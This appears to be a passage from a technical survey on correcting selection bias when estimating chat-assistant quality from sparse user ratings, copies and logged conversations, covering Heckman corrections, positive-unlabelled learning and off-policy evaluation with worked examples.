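Suppose longer requests receive more ratings and lower scores. Either users are less satisfied with replies to long requests, or long requests encourage dissatisfied users to rate. If λ were a straight line, any mixture of these explanations would fit equally well. The analyst can distinguish them only by the curvature of λ, and the only reason to expect that particular curve is the assumption of a normal distribution.

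λ is nearly linear in c at the response rates found in chat products. As the response rate rises from 0.5% to 5%, the range that Morandi and Viswanathan consider typical, λ falls from 2.89 to 2.06 but never differs from a straight line in c by more than 0.01. If the log distinguishes only two groups, such as coding and writing requests, even this slight curvature doesn't help, because the data give two mean ratings and the analyst needs to estimate three quantities, the true mean for each group and ρσ.

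In *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, Howe (2026) measured the consequences in simulations where the correlation between the errors was 0.9. Neural networks predicted an outcome in regions where they saw at most 30% of cases. Unweighted networks had an average bias of 0.44, and weighting by the true selection probabilities increased it to 0.68. Heckman's two-step method reduced the bias to 0.002 when it had an excluded variable, but without one the bias was 0.78.

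Maximum likelihood also failed without the excluded variable, with a bias of 0.58. Its 90% intervals still contained the outcome about 85% of the time, because they had become very wide. An analyst who checked only how often the intervals contained the outcome could miss the bias.

#### The econometric critique and replies

*The Heckman Correction for Sample Selection and Its Critique* (Puhani, 2000) reviews simulation studies of the two-step method and recommends checking for collinearity first. Collinearity means some variables in a regression nearly duplicate others, as λ does when it is almost a straight line in X. If collinearity is low, maximum likelihood is the best choice and the two-step method gives reasonable results. If it is high, Puhani found that ordinary regression on the observed cases is the most robust of the simple methods.

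Ordinary regression estimates are still biased by selection, but they are fairly stable. The corrected estimates can vary so much that any single one is likely to be further from the truth.

Bushway and colleagues found that 21 of 25 articles in *Criminology* that used Heckman's correction had no excluded variable. Many authors got similar results with and without the correction and concluded that selection was not a problem. Economists tend to suspect in such cases that the correction has failed. Bushway and colleagues think researchers without a suitable variable should report the uncorrected estimate and admit the problem.

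The economists Leung and Yu suggest that the method can work without an excluded variable if the regression's condition number, which measures how much small changes in the data can alter the results, is below 20. The econometrician Francis Vella objects that this depends on the errors following a normal distribution even at the extremes. Leung and Yu's simulations used normal errors, so they couldn't test what happens when errors aren't normal.

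Vella's objection is serious for star ratings because a normal curve with a mean of 4.03 and a standard deviation of 1.2 would put about a fifth of users above five stars. Yamagata and Orme (2005), in *On testing sample selection bias under the multicollinearity problem*, found in simulations that when collinearity is high, non-normal errors can make maximum likelihood falsely indicate severe selection. The usual test of whether the coefficient on λ is zero can also be unreliable. A chat analyst without an excluded variable should therefore not trust the corrected mean or the test.

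### An adaptation to search ranking

*Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems* (Ovaisi, Ahsan and colleagues, 2020) adapts the method to search engines. Users click only on documents the engine shows them, so a new ranking algorithm trained on clicks may never learn that an unseen document was relevant. The researchers first used a probit model to predict whether the engine would show a document. They then added λ to a linear regression that predicted clicks, and ranked documents by its predictions.

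They tested this on Yahoo data in which experts had judged each document's relevance. A basic algorithm ranked the documents, and they simulated clicks on the top k results, with k between 1 and 30. They also simulated position bias, the tendency to click on higher-ranked results. At the moderate setting, simulated users were a tenth as likely to click on a relevant document in tenth place as on one in first place.

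Their method, Heckman^rank, competed with an existing method that weights each click according to its position. The main tests used the smaller of two Yahoo datasets:

| Position bias | Accurate clicks | 10% of clicks on irrelevant documents |
|---|---|---|
| None or low | Heckman^rank better | Heckman^rank better |
| Moderate | Heckman^rank better on the average rank of relevant documents, worse on the quality of the top ten | Heckman^rank better |
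| High | Weighting better | Weighting better |

On the larger dataset, with accurate clicks, Heckman^rank gave relevant documents a better average rank at every level of position bias tested. On the smaller one, its performance stayed fairly stable as the share of mistaken clicks rose to 30%, while the other methods got worse.

These results offer little support for using the method on chat ratings. Ovaisi and colleagues used the same features in both equations, so they had no excluded variable. The basic algorithm also used recorded features to choose which documents to show, so the log could explain much of the selection. In a chat log, the most troubling selection comes from users' unrecorded reasons for rating.

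In *Unbiased Top-k Learning to Rank with Causal Likelihood Decomposition*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2022) question how the 2020 study combined its corrections for position and selection bias. They argue that correcting the two biases separately can still leave a biased ranking, because position and selection jointly determine clicks. They fit both in a single model, which outperformed the earlier methods on two public datasets.

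### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down

The two-step method is for outcomes on a continuous scale. Star ratings roughly approximate one, but thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings do not. Bushway and colleagues warn that there is no simple two-step version for yes-or-no outcomes.

A common alternative is a bivariate probit model with selection. It assumes that a user who rates gives a thumbs-up when a hidden satisfaction score exceeds zero, and it estimates the equations for satisfaction and for the decision to rate together. If m is the average hidden score, measured in standard deviations, the probability that a user rates and gives a thumbs-up is Φ₂(m, c; ρ), the joint normal probability that the hidden score and the inclination to rate are both above zero.

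Suppose 5% of users answer the faint request and 41.6% of those give a thumbs-up, while 20% answer the prominent request and 56.4% of those give a thumbs-up. The bivariate model reproduces these figures if the correlation is −0.5 and 80% of all users are satisfied. Applying the linear two-step method to the same percentages would give 88% instead of 80%.

This model still relies on normality to describe silent users, and in practice it needs an excluded variable. Bushway and colleagues mention a study of police stops in which the bivariate probit model produced no estimate because the researchers had no such variable.

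### Features taken from text

Developers often represent a conversation as an embedding, a list of hundreds of numbers that a language model computes from the text. According to *On Prediction Feature Assignment in the Heckman Selection Model* (2023), the response equation should contain every feature in the outcome equation plus others that don't affect the outcome. An embedding therefore belongs in both equations. It can't serve as the variable excluded from the outcome equation, because almost anything in a request or reply might affect satisfaction.

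A flexible model can also learn to reproduce λ from the text. In Howe's early tests, a neural network that estimated both equations at once absorbed the correction into its outcome prediction and estimated a correlation of 0.16 when the true value was 0.8. Holding the correlation at zero for the first 100 of 1,500 rounds of training solved the problem when an excluded variable was available. Howe recommends the two-step method because it doesn't need this adjustment.

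A randomised request makes the problem easier because the analyst can compare similar conversations in the two groups. If f(x) is the average satisfaction for text x, then under the model, mean ratings are f(x) + ρσλ₁(x) after the faint request and f(x) + ρσλ₂(x) after the prominent one. Subtracting the second from the first removes f(x), however complicated it is, and leaves ρσ(λ₁(x) − λ₂(x)). The analyst can then estimate ρσ without separating its effect on ratings from the effect of the text's meaning.

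This calculation assumes that ρσ is the same for all texts. If unhappy programmers are especially likely to rate but unhappy novelists are not, the analyst needs a separate estimate of ρσ for each group, which requires many more ratings.

### Selection at every turn

A rating of the third reply exists only if the user continued after the first and second replies and then chose to rate. Each of these three choices needs its own selection equation, and the unrecorded causes of each choice may be related to satisfaction. *Consistency of Heckman-type two-step Estimators for the Multivariate Sample-Selection Model* examines two-step methods for systems with several selection equations.

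With one decision to stay and one to rate, the average observed score would be

Xβ + ρ₁σλ(c₁) + ρ₂σλ(c₂)

if the unrecorded causes of the two decisions were unrelated to each other. Here c₁ and ρ₁ belong to the decision to stay, and c₂ and ρ₂ to the decision to rate. But an impatient user may be both more likely to leave and less likely to rate. The correct terms then depend on the correlation between the decisions, and the simple sum is wrong.

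The decision to stay and the decision to rate also each need a variable that affects the decision without affecting satisfaction. A randomised rating request can correct for who rates the third reply, but not for who reaches it. Finding a variable for staying is harder, because most things that keep people in a conversation also change their experience of it. For example, a randomly assigned message limit would affect who stays, but users who know about the limit may resent it or write differently.

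A company that randomises how prominent the request is anew at the third reply can at least estimate satisfaction among users who got that far. If it instead assigns each user a faint or prominent request for the whole conversation, repeated requests may drive some people away before the third reply, leaving two groups that are no longer comparable.

### Has anyone used it for feedback on language models?

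No published work appears to apply Heckman's correction to user feedback on language models. The closest work uses other methods. Morandi and Viswanathan mention Heckman's model as a classic tool for selection bias but build on post-stratification instead.

*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) ranks language models from people's choices between replies. It assumes that preferences are missing at random and that every pair of models has some chance of being compared. According to the paper, if these assumptions fail, no method can guarantee an unbiased estimate without further assumptions or information.

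Howe applied the correction to published scores on AI benchmarks, which researchers may be more likely to report when the results are good. Howe had no excluded variable, and in 8 of 13 analyses the estimated correlation reached its limit of 1 or −1, a common sign that the data can't determine it. Howe presents the exercise as a warning and suggests that page limits or dataset release dates might provide a suitable variable. Chat companies can get one more easily by randomising their own rating requests.

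## Estimating quality when response rates are unknown

An analyst without a randomised rating request can try to estimate satisfaction and response rates together from the feedback in the log. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 replies and receives 20 thumbs-up and 40 thumbs-down. Let q be quality, meaning the share of replies that satisfy the user. Let r₊ be the share of satisfied users who rate, and r₋ the share of dissatisfied users who rate. The counts give two equations:

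q × r₊ = 20/1,000 = 2%

(1 − q) × r₋ = 40/1,000 = 4%

Two equations with three unknowns leave quality undetermined. In the earlier example, quality could be 50%, with response rates of 4% and 8%, or 80%, with response rates of 2.5% and 20%.

Dividing the first equation by the second gives q/(1 − q) = (20/40) × (r₋/r₊). The analyst therefore needs only the ratio of the two response rates. A ratio of 2 means quality is 50%, and a ratio of 8 means it is 80%.

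### Sharing response rates between topics

Splitting the log by topic helps if satisfied users rate equally often in every topic, and dissatisfied users do too. Topic is then a shadow variable, related to whether users rate only through their satisfaction. Without such an assumption, splitting doesn't help, because each topic adds two equations and three unknowns.

Suppose 1,000 coding replies receive 20 thumbs-up and 40 thumbs-down, while 1,000 writing replies receive 10 thumbs-up and 120 thumbs-down. If response rates are the same for both topics, the only ones that fit are 2.5% for good replies and 20% for bad ones, so 80% of the coding replies and 40% of the writing replies are good.

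This calculation goes wrong if response rates differ between topics. Suppose dissatisfied users rate writing replies only 10% of the time, so those replies receive 60 thumbs-down instead of 120. The only shared rates that fit are now 4% for satisfied users and 8% for dissatisfied ones, and the quality estimates fall to 50% for coding and 25% for writing. The estimated average is 37.5% instead of the true 60%, even though the fit is still perfect. With three or more topics, there are more equations than unknowns, so a poor fit can sometimes show that the rates aren't shared.

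### Adding prior knowledge about who responds

Morandi and Viswanathan tested whether rough knowledge of response rates is enough to estimate quality. They took 5,000 requests from UltraFeedback, each with four replies that GPT-4 had scored from 1 to 10, and counted replies scoring 7 or more as satisfactory.

To find topics, they turned each request into an embedding, compressed it to five numbers, and grouped the requests that lay close together, which produced 18 topics. They then simulated honest ratings. In each topic, satisfied users rated at a rate drawn at random between 2% and 12%, and dissatisfied users rated one to ten times as often as satisfied ones.

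Their models are hierarchical, meaning they produce a separate estimate for each topic but assume that the topics resemble each other. The estimate for a topic with few ratings therefore moves towards the average. Suppose the other topics carry as much weight as ten ratings, four of them positive. A topic with two ratings, both positive, then gets an estimate of (4 + 2)/(10 + 2), or 50%, instead of 100%. The final figure is the average of the topic estimates, weighted by each topic's share of all replies.

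Morandi and Viswanathan compared five such models, one of which ignores topics, with the raw average and inverse probability weighting:

| Method | Assumption about response rates | Estimated quality | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw average | Equal for everyone | 26.2% | – |
| Weighting | Equal within each topic | 37.9% | – |
| Basic | Equal within each topic | 36.4% | 33–40% |
| Enhanced | Depend on satisfaction, the same in every topic | 84.7% | 83–86% |
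| Hierarchical-Sentiment | Depend on satisfaction and topic, weak priors | 30.0% | 14–53% |
| Corrected-Global | Depend on satisfaction, topics ignored | 37.1% | 19–59% |
| Hierarchical-Informed | Depend on satisfaction and topic, informed priors | 54.8% | 38–72% |
| Truth | | 62.5% | |

A prior describes how plausible each value is before the data are taken into account. The informed model's priors assume that satisfied users typically rate about 7% of the time and that dissatisfied users are typically about 2.5 times as likely to rate. Both priors are wide; for example, the second gives about a two-thirds chance that the ratio in a topic is between 1.4 and 4.6. The model includes no such information about quality.

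The Hierarchical-Sentiment model used the same weak priors for satisfied and dissatisfied users, which probably pulled it towards equal response rates and so towards the raw average.

The informed model also held up when the researchers changed how strongly dissatisfaction affected rating:

| Largest possible ratio of response rates | Error of raw average | Error of weighting | Error of informed model |
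|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 points | 0.2 points | 12.5 points |
| 3 | 18.0 points | 11.8 points | 4.4 points |
| 10 | 36.3 points | 24.6 points | 7.7 points |
| 30 | 43.0 points | 31.2 points | 12.9 points |

In the first row, satisfied and dissatisfied users rate equally often. The informed model does worst there because its priors expect a difference.

The researchers also repeated the main simulation 50 times with new response rates. The informed model's 95% interval included the true value every time, while the basic model's never did. But the informed model's intervals were typically 40 points wide, often too wide to distinguish a mediocre assistant from a good one. The estimates were too low in 45 of the 50 runs.

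These tests favoured the informed model. Its prior for how often satisfied users leave ratings was centred on 7%, the midpoint of the simulator's range of 2% to 12%. All 50 runs drew their rates from that range, so they don't show how the model would do in a product where satisfied users rate 0.5% of the time. The simulated users also gave feedback on 16.7% of interactions, far more than in a typical product.

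The clustering algorithm also labelled 49% of the interactions as noise because their requests weren't close enough to others, and the researchers dropped them. They argue that such requests are too scattered to support an estimate. The methods ranked in the same order of accuracy when the researchers required larger clusters. However, this doesn't show that users of a real product would be just as satisfied with the responses to the dropped requests. An assistant may do worse on unusual requests, which the estimate would leave out.

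### What a dashboard can't show

The informed model depends on its priors, so an analyst needs a good source for them. A company's dashboard shows how many thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings it receives per interaction, but not what share of satisfied users leave a rating, because nobody knows how many users are satisfied.

Morandi and Viswanathan acknowledge this and suggest, as a shortcut, setting the priors as if quality were about 50%. The typical response rate of satisfied users is then twice the share of interactions that get a thumbs-up, and the ratio of response rates equals the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up. In the opening example, this gives a response rate of 4% and a ratio of 2, the values that make quality 50%.

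They argue that this isn't circular because the priors allow for any quality between 30% and 70%, which they consider a wider range than is reasonable for a commercial product. Yet the deployed system they cite had an estimated quality of 83%. In the opening example, if the analyst considered all levels of quality equally likely beforehand, priors as wide as theirs would make a quality of 50% about 22 times as plausible as 80%. This difference comes entirely from the priors, since the counts fit both equally well.

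The shortcut can also conflict with the default priors. About 80% of the Claude ratings behind *Who's in Charge?* were thumbs-up. For these ratings, the shortcut would centre the ratio on about 0.25, which implies a quality of 50%, whereas the default ratio of 2.5 would imply 91%.

Morandi and Viswanathan also cite industry surveys that put the ratio of negative to positive feedback between 1.5 and 6, but this ratio depends on the quality of the replies as well as on who rates them. A company could measure the response rates themselves by auditing a random sample of replies. The priors may then remain useful for later versions of the assistant, provided that users respond to the rating buttons in the same way. A better assistant might change how users respond, for example by raising their expectations.

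### Why the best-fitting model may be wrong

Three of Morandi and Viswanathan's models nearly tied on leave-one-out cross-validation, a standard test of how well a model predicts each piece of data (here, a topic's feedback counts) from the rest. The informed, basic and weak-prior models scored −133.6, −134.7 and −135.1, where higher is better. The model with shared response rates scored −220.9, low enough to reject it.

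Morandi and Viswanathan warn that choosing a model by predictive fit will, on average, favour the wrong one. Their main result doesn't show this, since the most accurate model also had the best predictive fit, though by a margin too small to be meaningful. There is still reason to expect the problem, because cross-validation tends to penalise complexity that doesn't improve predictions, and a model that assumes equal response rates is simpler than one that lets them differ.

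They recommend testing models on simulated data where the truth is known. This can expose a bad method, but it shows only how a method performs under the response patterns that someone thought to simulate.

Another of their checks is to make the topics finer or coarser and see whether the estimate changes. If it does, users within a topic probably differ in ways that affect both satisfaction and rating. The estimate may be wrong even if it doesn't change. For instance, if dissatisfied users are five times as likely as satisfied users to rate in every topic, a model that assumes equal rates can be off by about the same amount however finely the analyst divides the log.

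### ImplicitRM: learning from copied replies

Copies are harder to interpret than ratings because users who don't copy a reply may still like it. The log therefore supplies one equation for each kind of reply, with two unknowns:

copy rate = share of users who like the reply × share of those users who copy it

ImplicitRM, the method of Wang and colleagues, divides replies into four groups, according to whether the user likes the reply and whether the user is inclined to act. Suppose users copy 100 of 1,000 replies. Two of the possible explanations are:

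| Group | Copied? | 50% liked, 20% inclined to act | 20% liked, 50% inclined to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes it, inclined to act | Yes | 100 | 100 |
| Likes it, not inclined to act | No | 400 | 100 |
| Dislikes it, inclined to act | No | 100 | 400 |
| Dislikes it, not inclined to act | No | 400 | 400 |

To train the reward model, the researchers first use a language model to turn each request and reply into an embedding. Two small neural networks read the embedding. One estimates the probability that the user likes the reply, and the other estimates the probability that the user is inclined to act. Training then repeats three steps:

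1. Put every copied reply in the first group, and use the two networks' estimates to calculate the probability that each uncopied reply belongs to each of the other groups.
2. Adjust the first network towards the combined probability of the two groups that like the reply.
3. Adjust the second network towards the combined probability of the two groups that are inclined to act.

The first network becomes the reward model. In Wang and colleagues' tests, ImplicitRM scored much higher than the simplest model, which treats uncopied replies as disliked, but only 0.03 to 0.05 higher than the best rivals, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Those rivals scored 0.28 on HelpSteer, 0.48 on UltraFeedback and 0.75 on PKU-SafeRLHF. On HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, some rivals had a smaller average absolute error than ImplicitRM.

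The advantage over the simplest model was largest when copies were rare. On UltraFeedback, the gap in scores was about 0.65 when simulated users copied 10% of the replies they liked, and 0.10 when they copied 90%.

Wang and colleagues also used the reward models to train two small Qwen models to give safe replies. They used DeepSeek-V3.2 to judge the replies to three sets of harmful requests. For the larger Qwen model, the share of safe replies on HarmBench was 84% after training with the simplest reward model, 91% with the best alternative and 93% with ImplicitRM. ImplicitRM also scored highest on the other two sets, and on all three with the smaller model.

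This shows that a more accurate reward model can improve an assistant, but it is weak evidence about learning from real copies. The simulated users "liked" a reply when annotators had rated it less harmful. Real users often want more harmful replies, as the praise for compliance with improper requests in LMSYS suggests. The judge also counted every refusal of a harmful request as safe, and the test didn't check whether the models had started refusing harmless ones.

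### What the proof of unbiasedness assumes

Wang and colleagues prove that ImplicitRM is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct. But calculating those probabilities requires knowing how likely users are to like each reply, which is what the method is supposed to learn.

The training loop may not correct a wrong starting point. Suppose the networks start with the estimates in the table's first explanation, 50% liked and 20% inclined to act. The method then counts 400 of the 900 uncopied replies as liked. Adding the 100 copied replies gives 500 out of 1,000, so the next estimate is again 50%. If the networks instead start with 20% liked and 50% inclined to act, the method counts 100 uncopied replies as liked. The total is then 200 out of 1,000, and the next estimate is again 20%.

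If both estimates start at 50%, they predict too many copies, so repeated updates lower both to about 32%, where their product is roughly 10%. The loop finds two numbers with the right product, but the starting point determines which two. A real dataset contains many kinds of reply, and flexible networks can fit a different pair of numbers to each.

*Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) had already described a very similar loop and a danger in this kind of objective. A model that predicts users like every reply gets a perfect score, because it also counts every uncopied reply as liked. ImplicitRM holds the group probabilities fixed during each update and smooths them slightly, so training may not end with such a model, but a low value of the objective is still not evidence that the reward model is right.

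### A simulation without the hardest problem

For a given text, ImplicitRM's formulas treat liking a reply and being inclined to act as unrelated. In Wang and colleagues' simulation the two are related, because every user who likes a reply starts out inclined to act, compared with half of those who dislike it. The simulation then hides copies at random until the chosen share of liked replies counts as copied.

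The mismatch is harmless because a user who dislikes a reply doesn't copy it either way. A more serious problem is that random hiding gives every liked reply the same chance of being copied. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the simulation therefore leaves out the difference between factual answers and conversation that they designed ImplicitRM to handle.

They also tested a version of ImplicitRM in which the network that estimates inclination to act was frozen at its starting values. The score on HelpSteer fell from 0.31 to 0.22, which they interpret as evidence that the inclination varies between replies. But in this simulation the inclination doesn't vary among liked replies, so the fall may only show that the starting values were poor.

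In a better test, simulated users would copy 60% of the factual answers they like and 5% of the conversational replies they like. Researchers could then check whether ImplicitRM recovers the satisfaction rate for each type without labels showing which replies are factual and which are conversational.

### When positive examples are enough

Learning from copies is an example of *positive-unlabelled learning*, in which some positive examples have labels and the rest of the data could be positive or negative. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives the example of medical records, which list the diseases doctors have diagnosed but not the ones a patient doesn't have.

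The simplest assumption is that labels are *selected completely at random*, meaning that every positive example has the same chance c of getting one. For copies, this gives

P(copied | text) = c × P(liked | text)

An analyst can then rank replies correctly without knowing c, because the reply most likely to be copied is also the one most likely to be liked. That may be enough for a reward model, which mainly has to rank replies. Part of the simplest model's poor score in Wang and colleagues' simulation therefore comes from predictions that are too low, not from misranking replies.

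If c varies, the ranking can be wrong. Suppose users like 50% of an assistant's coding replies and copy 60% of those, while they like 90% of its conversational replies and copy 5% of those. The copy rates are 30% and 4.5%, so the coding replies look much better even though users like fewer of them.

Estimating the share of liked replies requires a value for c, and even a constant c isn't identified without a further assumption. Bekker and Davis list four, from strongest to weakest:

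- **No overlap.** The text fully determines whether a user likes a reply, so no kind of reply pleases some users and disappoints others.
- **An anchor set.** Users like every reply in some group that the analyst can define by a few recorded features.
- **A positive function.** Users like every reply in some group, but any rule may define the group.
- **Irreducibility.** The disliked replies are not a mixture that includes a group with the same distribution of texts as the liked ones.

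An anchor set is the easiest to apply. If users like every correct unit conversion and copy 20% of them, then c is 20%. If they copy 10% of all replies, they must like 50% of all replies. This works only if users copy other replies they like as often as they copy unit conversions.

The no-overlap assumption is implausible for chat because tastes differ. Two people may send the same request, receive the same reply and disagree about how good the reply is.

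### When willingness to copy varies

Labels are *selected at random* when the chance of labelling a positive example depends on its recorded features. This assumption is more realistic for copies, but it makes the model harder to identify. The model has two sets of probabilities: that each example is positive, and that it is labelled if positive. Weng and Engelhard (2026), in *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?*, point out that an analyst can multiply one set by a constant and divide the other by it, or swap the two sets, without changing the fit.

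Assuming a particular mathematical form removes some of the ambiguity. Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022), in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, prove that if both probabilities are logistic functions of the features, only two solutions remain, and they differ only in which function is assigned to which probability. An analyst who knows that users copy code more readily than conversation might be able to tell which is which. However, the proof relies on the logistic form, so it does not cover ImplicitRM's more flexible networks.

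Bekker and colleagues propose letting the chance of labelling depend on fewer features than the chance of being positive. For example, whether a user copies a reply they like might depend only on the task and the device, while whether they like it depends on the whole text. c is then constant within each combination of task and device, so the analyst can estimate it there using one of the four assumptions above.

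The features left out of the copying model are shadow variables. A program passing its tests could be one if it affects whether users like the code but not whether users who like it go on to copy it. Reply length probably couldn't be one, since people may like a long explanation and still not copy it.

Weng and Engelhard showed in simulations how much this restriction can matter. Some of their simulated patients had a disease that doctors might not diagnose before the study ended. Two features determined who had the disease, and two others affected how soon doctors diagnosed it. When they gave all four features to both parts of a model based on Bekker and colleagues' approach, it "completely fails". When they told the model which features affected diagnosis, it did almost as well as a model trained on everyone's true disease status. Like the version that failed, ImplicitRM gives both of its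 networks the same full embedding.

The timing of a diagnosis can also help separate patients without the disease from those who are diagnosed later. Weng and Engelhard found that timing was worth using mainly when the analyst couldn't tell which features affected diagnosis. Timing would probably help less when the signal is whether a user copies a reply, because a user who likes a reply may never copy it, however long the company keeps recording.

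## Estimating how a different assistant would have done

A company that wants to replace its assistant has a log of how users reacted to the old one but needs to know how they would react to the new one. *Off-policy evaluation* uses data collected under one policy (the logging policy, here the old assistant) to estimate how another (the target policy, here the new assistant) would perform. The company would need this method even if users rated every reply, because all the ratings would be for the old assistant's replies.

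### Why the user's behaviour cancels out

Suppose an assistant chooses between a brief and a detailed reply at each turn. The logging policy picks each half the time, while the target policy would pick the detailed one 85% of the time. Logged conversations with mostly detailed replies should count for more, because the target policy would produce them more often.

The probability of a whole conversation is a product of user terms and assistant terms, as Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025) write it in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*. Under the logging policy it is

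P(u₁) × old(a₁ | h₁) × P(u₂ | h₁, a₁) × old(a₂ | h₂) × …

Here uₜ is the user's message at turn t, aₜ is the reply, and hₜ is the conversation up to and including uₜ. The term old(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability that the logging policy gives that reply. Under the target policy, new(aₜ | hₜ) replaces old(aₜ | hₜ) and the user terms stay the same. Dividing the new probability by the old one cancels the user terms and leaves the *trajectory weight*:

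W = new(a₁ | h₁)/old(a₁ | h₁) × new(a₂ | h₂)/old(a₂ | h₂) × …

The average of W times the outcome over logged conversations equals the average outcome under the target policy. In the example, W is (0.85/0.5)² = 2.89 for a conversation with two detailed replies, 1.7 × 0.3 = 0.51 for one with a detailed reply and a brief one, and 0.3² = 0.09 for one with two brief replies.

The analyst doesn't need a model of how people write, because the user terms cancel. These terms include the probabilities that the user leaves or rates a reply. However, weighting can't fill in missing ratings.

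The cancellation assumes that a user reacts the same way to the same conversation, whichever assistant produced it. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) makes this assumption explicit by letting the user's next message depend only on the conversation so far. This assumption fails if the new assistant is slower or has a better reputation and users react to that as well as to the text. The cancellation also requires that the same kinds of people arrive with the same requests.

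The log must also include any information that the old assistant used to choose its replies and that predicts how users react, such as the assistant's memory of the user. Otherwise the weights can't remove confounding, as in the example where technical replies looked better because they mostly went to experts.

### Three estimators

Suppose the logging policy answers 1,000 requests with 800 brief replies, which satisfy 60% of users, and 200 detailed ones, which satisfy 80%. Every user gives a rating. The target policy would give brief replies to 20% of requests and detailed replies to 80%, so it would satisfy 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 80%, or 76%, of users.

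| Method | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the log | (480 + 160)/1,000 | 64% |
| Direct, with a model that predicts 70% for every reply | 70% | 70% |
| Importance-weighted | (480 × 0.25 + 160 × 4)/1,000 | 76% |
| Doubly robust, with the same wrong model | 70% + (−80 × 0.25 + 20 × 4)/1,000 | 76% |

The direct estimator fits a model m that predicts satisfaction from the request and reply, then averages its predictions over the replies the target policy would give. The importance-weighted estimator averages W × Y, where Y is 1 if the user was satisfied. Brief replies get a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and detailed ones get 0.8/0.2 = 4.

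The doubly robust estimator adds a weighted correction to the direct one:

estimate = average of m over the target's replies + average of W × (Y − m) over the logged replies

As with missing ratings, it gives the right answer if either the model or the weights are right.

If only some users rate replies, each rating also needs a second weight, equal to one over the probability that the reply gets rated. A detailed reply with a 5% chance of a rating would then have a total weight of 4 × 20 = 80. The second weight works only if the ratings are missing at random.

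The direct estimator is easy to apply to the first reply, because the company can run the new assistant on the logged requests. Later replies are harder. The user's second message responds to what the old assistant wrote, so the analyst needs a model of what the user would have written to the new one.

### Ten turns can use up 98% of the sample

Multiplying ratios over many turns makes a few conversations dominate the estimate. The *second moment* of a ratio, which is the average of its square, measures how uneven the weights are. Suppose the logged assistant gives brief and detailed replies equally often, while the different assistant gives one of the two 85% of the time. The ratios are then 0.85 / 0.5 = 1.7 and 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.3, and the second moment is 0.5 × 1.7² + 0.5 × 0.3², or about 1.5.

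If the second moment is 1.5 at every turn, regardless of the earlier turns, the second moment of W after T turns is 1.5 to the power T. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted conversations that would give roughly the same precision. Because W averages 1, it is about the number of conversations divided by the second moment of W.

| Turns | Second moment of W | Share of the sample left | Effective size of a log of 10,000 |
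|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 67% | 6,667 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 30% | 2,963 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 13% | 1,317 |
| 10 | 57.7 | 1.7% | 173 |
| 20 | 3,325 | 0.03% | 3 |

An analyst can reduce the variance of the estimate by weighting a rating of the third reply with only the first three replies' ratios, since later replies can't have affected it. Most chats are also short, so they need few ratios, but an analyst who wants to know how a new assistant would handle long projects has to rely on the few long chats.

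### Why free text has so little overlap

Overlap is the condition that the logging policy had some chance of giving each reply the target policy might give. This is easy to meet when there are only two styles to choose from, but two assistants writing free text will almost never produce the same 200-word answer.

A language model writes a reply as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. The probability of the reply is the product of the tokens' probabilities. If the new model gives each token of a logged reply a probability 5% lower than the old model did, the ratio of the new probability to the old for a 200-token reply is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,000. Many assistants also never choose tokens below a certain probability, so the old assistant could not have given some of the replies that the new one might give.

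Most weights in a log of ordinary size are then close to zero. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) shows that the doubly robust estimator's correction therefore nearly vanishes, so it usually repeats the direct estimator's errors. Occasionally, one enormous weight makes its estimate badly wrong. Companies that use a model through another firm's interface also often can't obtain the probabilities needed to calculate the weights.

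One solution is to redefine the action as a choice from a short list, such as whether to reply briefly or in detail, or whether to search the web. The ratios then stay moderate, and the analyst can estimate the old assistant's probabilities from the log. But the estimate applies only to a target policy that differs from the old assistant in how it makes these choices, not in how it writes the text. If a new model's detailed replies are better than the old one's, the estimate will not reflect the improvement, because this method treats all detailed replies to similar requests as interchangeable.

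### A health coach with seven users

Ozolcer and Bae (2025) took this approach in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*. Seven students uploaded data from their phones and talked to an AI health coach over several days. They rated 280 of its 350 replies from one to five stars.

The researchers treated each of the coach's replies as a choice of tool (web search, running code, sending an email or none) and a choice of style (concise or detailed). They had not recorded the probabilities of these choices, so they trained classifiers to estimate them from the conversation and the user's characteristics. The classifier for style was better calibrated than the one for tools, whose probabilities were off by about 16 percentage points on average.

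To estimate satisfaction, they used a doubly robust formula that multiplied the ratio for the two decisions by a second weight, one over the estimated probability of a response. With an 80% response rate, the second weight averaged about 1.25. At a typical product's rate of 1%, it would be about 100. They capped the ratios at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of them, or about one reply.

Ozolcer and Bae compared four policies for using tools. Always using a tool had the highest total score, 0.304, while never using one scored 0.044. But the 95% interval for the top score ran from 0.001 to 0.524, and always using a tool did slightly worse than never using one on both components they reported separately. The total weights satisfaction and tool success differently depending on the user's health literacy, so the ranking depends on how they chose to combine the scores.

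The results also differed between groups. The table shows the estimated effect of always using a tool compared with never using one. The objective score combines tool success with signs of engagement. Self-efficacy is a person's confidence that they can cope with difficulties.

| Health literacy | Self-efficacy | Change in objective score | Change in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | +0.575 | −0.107 |
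| High | Low | +0.595 | +0.525 |
| Low | Low | +0.165 | −0.431 |
| Low | High | −0.315 | −1.436 |

Heavy tool use appears to please one group and displease the other three. But with seven people in four groups, at least one group has only one person. The table is a good reason to report results by group, but it is weak evidence about people with low health literacy in general.

Ozolcer and Bae do not claim an unbiased estimate of long-term value. Their method changes the decision at one turn and leaves the earlier conversation unchanged. The coach's tool use peaked at 70% of replies between turns 5 and 10 and was 26% after turn 15. A coach that always used tools would have produced later conversations unlike most of those in the log, perhaps with more tired users.

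### ENIGMA: estimating the ratio directly

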